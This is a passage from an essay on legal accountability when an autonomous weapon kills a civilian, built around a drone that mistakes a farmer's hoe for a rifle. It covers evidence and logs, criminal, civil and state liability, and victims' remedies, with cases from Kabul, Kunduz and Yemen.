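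A later strike closely resembles the farmer's case. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul watched a man load water containers into a car, mistook them for explosives, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military defended the strike at first. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, after *The New York Times* had examined security-camera footage and spoken to the man's relatives and colleagues. The military had video of the attack from the beginning, but at first interpreted it as the crew had.

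### Reconstructing the farmer's death

An investigator would begin with the usual evidence: the body, the hoe, the place where the farmer died and the people who saw it. To explain why the drone fired, the investigator would also need:

- the sensor data from the minutes before the attack, to see whether the hoe was clearly visible, what the man was doing and who else was nearby;
- the exact version of the software, with its settings, since an update can change what it recognises;
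- the target profile, including how certain the software had to be before it attacked;
- the results of tests and of the legal review, to learn whether anyone already knew that it confused farm tools with rifles;
- the orders and communications, to establish who activated the drone, over what area and for how long, and whether anyone received a warning or could have stopped it.

The sensor data and software would explain the error. The test results and orders are more directly relevant to the law because they show whether the people in charge could have foreseen the error and what precautions they took.

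A machine could record much of this automatically, so Alston thought unmanned weapons ought to make investigations easier. Heyns suggested in 2013 that states might require recording devices, and a review of the footage after every lethal use, as a condition of developing the weapons. A log can give the time, the image and the classification, whereas a soldier may forget what he saw or lie about it to avoid a court martial.

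Recordings have already helped investigators in one wartime case. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, and American aircraft killed many civilians. Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the German investigation, which the Court found adequate in 2021. The colonel said he had believed that only insurgents were present, and prosecutors could check his account against recordings of radio traffic and thermal images from the aircraft. The recordings helped to clear him, and they were useful because the authorities had secured them promptly and someone independent of him had examined them.

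An autonomous weapon's log may not survive for investigators to examine. Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit the target, and jamming can prevent them from sending data back. The designers also decide what the machine records. If it keeps only the final classification and discards the images, investigators can see that the drone classified something as a rifle but cannot check whether it was one.

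The software may also be opaque. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), Marijan, a researcher on military technology, explains that people cannot follow how a deep neural network, the kind of model common in image recognition, produces a particular output. Engineers can build a simpler model that approximates the network and is easier to explain, but the explanation it provides may be wrong. A log could therefore record that the software labelled the hoe a rifle, but not why.

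Investigators can learn something important to the legal question without understanding the network's internal workings. They can run the same version of the software on the saved images, then change the angle, the light or the tool and see when the label changes. They might find, for example, that it mistakes a hoe for a rifle in one image out of five. They can then ask whether the people who tested the drone found the same thing and whom they told. The method fails if the state has not kept the software and images, or if the system went on learning after deployment and nobody saved a copy of it as it was that day.

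Secrecy is the greater obstacle. Marijan expects military AI systems to remain highly classified, which would make outside evaluation difficult. Armed forces are more willing to ensure that their own operators understand a system than to let others examine it. They have some sound reasons, since details of how a system works could help an enemy interfere with it or corrupt its data. An independent investigator with security clearance could examine the software in private and publish the findings, which would meet much of the Protocol's standard. But the state would have to allow this, and the drone strikes give little reason to expect it to do so voluntarily.

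Before victims' families can ask for information about an attack, they need to know who carried it out. Wareham recorded that at the 2015 meeting, Greece asked whether autonomous weapons would make it difficult to trace an attack back to the perpetrator. A remotely piloted drone needs a control link, which others may be able to detect, but an autonomous drone can fly without one. If the farmer lived near a contested border and the drone blew itself up, his family might not know which government to ask for the log.

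## Responsibility and remedies when no person selects the target

Even if the farmer's family learns which state sent the drone and why it fired, they may find that nobody committed a crime. This accountability gap, in the strict sense, exists when an autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully and no person had the state of mind, or the control over events, that the law requires for responsibility. If a guilty officer escapes because evidence has vanished or prosecutors ignore the case, that is impunity, a different and much older problem.

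Discussions of the gap often run together three questions that belong to separate branches of law:

- Whom can a court punish? Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness.
- Who must pay the family? Civil law usually requires carelessness or a defective product, and a defendant whom the courts allow the family to sue.
- Which state is answerable? International law requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations.

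A state can be plainly answerable for a death even though no court could punish anyone for it.

In his 2013 report, Heyns wrote that robots have no moral agency and so cannot be held responsible for a death. His list of people who might be responsible resembled Alston's, but also included political leaders and those who build or sell the hardware. He feared that with so many people involved, none of them might be held responsible. If a weapon's nature made it impossible to assign responsibility, he wrote, its use should be considered unethical and unlawful.

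That conclusion was conditional, and Heyns suggested ways to avoid the problem. States could assign responsibility to someone before each use, divide it among the people who might be responsible, or amend the rules on command responsibility. He thought the law might also need to emphasize state responsibility more and individual responsibility less. There is no evidence that these passages came from Knuckey.

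### The operator and the commander

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the most detailed case that the accountability gap is real. It accepts that a court could convict someone who intentionally used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. Responsibility is harder to establish when the weapon does something its users neither wanted nor foresaw.

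For most war crimes, prosecutors must prove intent or, before some tribunals, recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The general rule in the International Criminal Court's statute is stricter and requires intent and knowledge, though a person who knows that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events counts as intending it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) stresses that having helped to cause a death is not enough. A soldier who launched a well-tested drone over the combat zone, with no reason to expect farmers there, would therefore not be a war criminal.

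The case would be different if the soldier had seen bad test results. Suppose the software mistook one hoe in five for a rifle, and there were twenty farmers with hoes in the fields. If the drone scanned each farmer once and its errors were independent, the chance that it would make no mistakes would be about 1 per cent. Someone who knew both figures and launched it anyway could hardly blame bad luck. Lawyers might still dispute whether he intended to attack civilians, but recklessness would be easy to show.

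The law of war crimes does not apply at the peacetime border post. Prosecutors would use ordinary criminal law, and many countries punish killing through gross negligence. The gap is therefore narrower there than on the battlefield, which is easy to overlook because most of the literature is about war crimes.

A commander can also be guilty of a subordinate's crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this doctrine to a machine. A robot can't form criminal intent, so there is no underlying crime. Its commander may have had no warning of what it would do. The commander may also be unable to stop an attack that takes a fraction of a second, and cannot punish a machine afterwards.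 Heyns also wondered whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for criminal liability to be fair.

The lack of an underlying crime is a serious obstacle unless states change the doctrine. The problem of knowledge looks easier to solve. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake would put a commander on notice about others with the same programming. It probably should, because identical software has identical faults, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence of what the next soldier will do. But before the first warning, a machine could kill repeatedly without any commander being at fault. The commander may therefore be innocent if the farmer was the drone's first victim, but has to explain why it was still flying if he was the second.

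*Mind the Gap* defines a robot's "criminal acts" as unlawful acts that would be crimes if someone did them with intent. This makes the gap look larger than it is. The farmer's death falls within the definition, but a soldier who honestly mistook the hoe for a rifle would not have committed a war crime, so the family has not lost a conviction because a machine was used. They would lose one if the machine did something a person could hardly do by honest mistake, such as shooting a man who is standing in plain view with his hands up. Such cases are probably rarer, but they are the ones in which people most expect a trial.

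### The programmer and the manufacturer

A programmer who designed a weapon to kill civilians could face prosecution. In other cases, the victim's family would have to bring a civil claim. Human Rights Watch examined such claims under American law because the United States is unusually open to lawsuits and leads in autonomous weapons technology.

The US government has given up much of its immunity from civil suits, but it kept exceptions for policy choices, wartime combat and claims arising in foreign countries. Contractors are also immune from claims over combat, and from claims over a weapon's design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide dangers it knew about. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, these rules stopped relatives from suing either the government or the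 manufacturer of the air-defence system.

If the drone at the border was American and the border was outside the United States, the foreign-country exception would block a claim against the government even in peacetime. The manufacturer would probably also avoid liability, unless it had known about the problem with hoes and concealed it.

Even if the company had no immunity, the family would still have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect means the product departs from its design, which is unlikely if every copy of the software makes the same mistake. A design defect, which means a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, is more promising. The family could argue that a drone that waited for a guard's confirmation would have been safer. The company would reply that the army had ordered one that did not wait. Both sides would need expert witnesses, and Heyns doubted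 that it was fair to expect victims to fund such a case in a foreign country.

These obstacles vary a lot between countries. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch's 2025 report with the same Harvard clinic, notes that the American exceptions for contractors apply only in the United States. *Mind the Gap* also warned that courts might not treat faulty software as a manufacturing defect, because nobody manufactures anything tangible. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly count software as a product. How they would apply to a weapon built to a government's order is untested.

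*A Hazard to Human Rights* also questions whether it would be fair to hold the makers of these weapons liable. It cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared this to holding parents responsible for the actions of children who have left home. The comparison works better for a system that keeps learning after it is deployed than for one that had a defect when it left the factory, such as being unable to recognise a hoe.

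A no-fault scheme could avoid these problems. The government would pay anyone who proves that the weapon harmed them, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this, and objects that compensation is different from accountability, since nobody has to admit a wrong. That is a fair criticism if the scheme is meant to replace justice, but the scheme would still get money to the farmer's family without a decade in court.

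### The state

Attribution is much easier for states than for individuals, because the acts of soldiers and police are the state's own. *Mind the Gap* concedes that lawyers could assign responsibility "relatively easily" to the state using the weapon. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility. If armies ever field systems that can rewrite their own rules of operation, Pacholska would treat them much like organs of the state, so that whatever they did would count as the state's conduct. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), the UN talks have similarly reaffirmed that a state remains responsible for the AI it deploys in armed conflict.

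A state is responsible for conduct attributed to it only if that conduct also breaches an obligation. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguish war crimes from violations of humanitarian law and from internationally wrongful acts in general. A state can break the law even if none of its soldiers commits a crime. But if the farmer's death in the combat zone was an error that breached neither body of law, the state owes no reparation for it. At the border post, the state would almost certainly be in breach.

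State responsibility also requires a state's involvement. If an armed group had sent the drone independently, the family would again have to look for a guilty individual, which is why Heyns made an exception for such groups when he called for more emphasis on states.

### What the family can claim

Human rights law lets the family bring their own claim against the state without first identifying a guilty person. In the Gibraltar case, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation even though no court had convicted the soldiers who shot the IRA members and an inquest jury had found the killings lawful. But the remedy can be modest. The Court awarded the relatives legal costs but no damages, because the dead had been planning a bombing.

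Article 2(3) of the Covenant requires states to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose rights they violate, even when the violators were acting officially. A competent authority must decide the claim, and the state must enforce the decision. As Human Rights Watch sets out, the Human Rights Committee and a set of UN principles adopted in 2005 explain what this involves. The state must investigate and, for serious violations, prosecute. It must also provide reparation, which can take several forms:

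- restitution, which is impossible after a death;
- compensation, for example for the income the farmer would have earned;
- rehabilitation, such as medical or psychological care for his family;
- satisfaction, which could be an apology and a public statement that he was a farmer, correcting the drone's record of an armed man;
- guarantees of non-repetition, such as grounding every drone that runs the same software until engineers have fixed the fault.

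The last of these could matter more with autonomous weapons than with soldiers, because correcting one fault corrects it in every copy.

Humanitarian law offers individuals much less. Additional Protocol I says that a party to a conflict that violates the rules must pay compensation where the case demands it, but governments and most national courts have treated this as an obligation between states. Relatives of the Iranian airliner's passengers could not win in an American court. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability. Relatives of people killed in the 2009 air strike near Kunduz sued Germany for damages. In 2016 its Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim, holding that international law gave them no individual right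 to compensation and that German state-liability law did not cover military operations abroad. Germany had made voluntary payments of about $5,000 per family.

*A Hazard to Human Rights* goes further and argues that the accountability gap itself would violate the right to a remedy, because victims would see nobody punished. This seems too strong, because the duty to prosecute applies where there is evidence of a crime. If a proper investigation finds no crime, a state that admits the violation, pays the family and repairs the software has done most of what Article 2(3) requires.

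Compensation cannot always replace a trial, however. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that had killed 39 people. Officials had known about the danger, and the Turkish courts had given two mayors token fines for neglecting their duties. The Court held that civil remedies can be enough when a death results from simple carelessness, but not when officials know that a dangerous activity threatens lives and fail to act. By the same reasoning, compensation would not be enough if a defence ministry knew its drones misidentified hoes as rifles and deployed them anyway.

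### Objections to the gap and to the remedy

Some critics argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because a person always decides to use the weapon. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, point out that commanders will still have to consider whether civilians are likely to be present and what the weapon can and can't do. They are right, so reckless deployment already falls under criminal law. But a careful commander can still deploy a weapon that does something terrible, so the objection only narrows the gap. It also doesn't affect the family's claim against the state.

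Anderson and Waxman put more weight on the argument that criminal trials are only one way of enforcing the laws of war. In their view, states have complied mainly because sanctions and other pressures fall on a whole side, which then plans its operations and writes its rules of engagement accordingly. They argue that insisting on criminal liability could block weapons that would reduce the harm of war. They also do not include the lack of anyone to punish among the grounds that make a weapon unlawful in itself, which are that it is indiscriminate by nature, that it causes unnecessary suffering, or that its users cannot control its harmful effects.

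That is a good answer to the claim that the gap alone makes these weapons illegal today. But Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty, so it can accept the point about existing law and still argue that only personal punishment deters individuals and satisfies victims. Whether this justifies a ban depends on how much deterrence would be lost and how many lives the weapons might save, and nobody has good figures for either. States could also try less drastic measures, such as Heyns's idea of naming a responsible person before each use, and the gap is a better argument for such rules than for a total ban.

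State responsibility does not satisfy the wish to see a person answer for a killing. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed proposes "imputed accountability", under which a person or institution answers for acts it may not have committed. Reed admits that a credible international mechanism for this would be hard to create. State responsibility is no objection to the family's claim, which is based on it.

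*A Hazard to Human Rights* argues that people can uphold the rights of others and can understand and face the consequences when they do not, while machines can do neither. This shows that punishing a soldier is at least possible. But human soldiers often go unpunished, and deterrence depends on how often punishment happens. If armies rarely prosecute soldiers, replacing them with machines loses less deterrence than the argument for a ban assumes. Poor enforcement against soldiers is no reason to deny the farmer's family a remedy, and if anything it makes the claim against the state more important.

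The most damaging objection to the human rights argument is that a right to a remedy has little practical value if no court will hear the case or the state will not admit to the strike. The American record in Yemen includes many examples, all involving drones or other weapons that people controlled.

In 2018, a missile hit a car carrying five civilian cousins near the village of Al Uqla. Four died, and the survivor, Adel Al Manthari, suffered severe burns and a fractured hip. The US military never paid him, according to The Intercept's *Civilian Victim of U.S. Drone Strike Starts GoFundMe to Save His Legs* (2022), and he had to raise money for treatment online. Another Yemeni, Faisal bin Ali Jaber, lost relatives in a 2012 strike that also killed three suspected militants. The Intercept (2014) reported that a Yemeni security official gave him a bag of new banknotes and told him they came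 from the US government. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the US military had a system for paying bereaved families. Jaber's family asked American courts to declare the strike unlawful, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it considered the decision to strike a political question.

Knuckey's own statements about remedies concern American strikes, not autonomous weapons. In a post of 19 August 2014, *Did the U.S. drone strike and secretly compensate Yemeni civilians?*, she discussed documents indicating that families had received more than $1 million after a strike in December 2013. Reprieve had obtained the documents, and she drew attention to a comment by one of its lawyers that they undermined American claims that the dead were not civilians. In a 2021 joint statement by her clinic and Mwatana for Human Rights, Knuckey welcomed the American military's admission of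 one more civilian death, but said its assessment of the harm was still far below what independent groups had documented. She also criticised the United States for refusing compensation. These statements are good evidence that she thinks victims of unlawful strikes should receive acknowledgement as well as money.

The practical objection applies equally to piloted drones, so it is not a reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular. It also does not defeat the legal claim, because a state that refuses to pay compensation still owes it. But it limits what the claim can achieve. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and Yemeni families have no regional court. They may not even get a denial to challenge. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* notes that local media reported several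 American strikes on Al Qaeda in 2025 and 2026, while the US government had not confirmed one since 2020.
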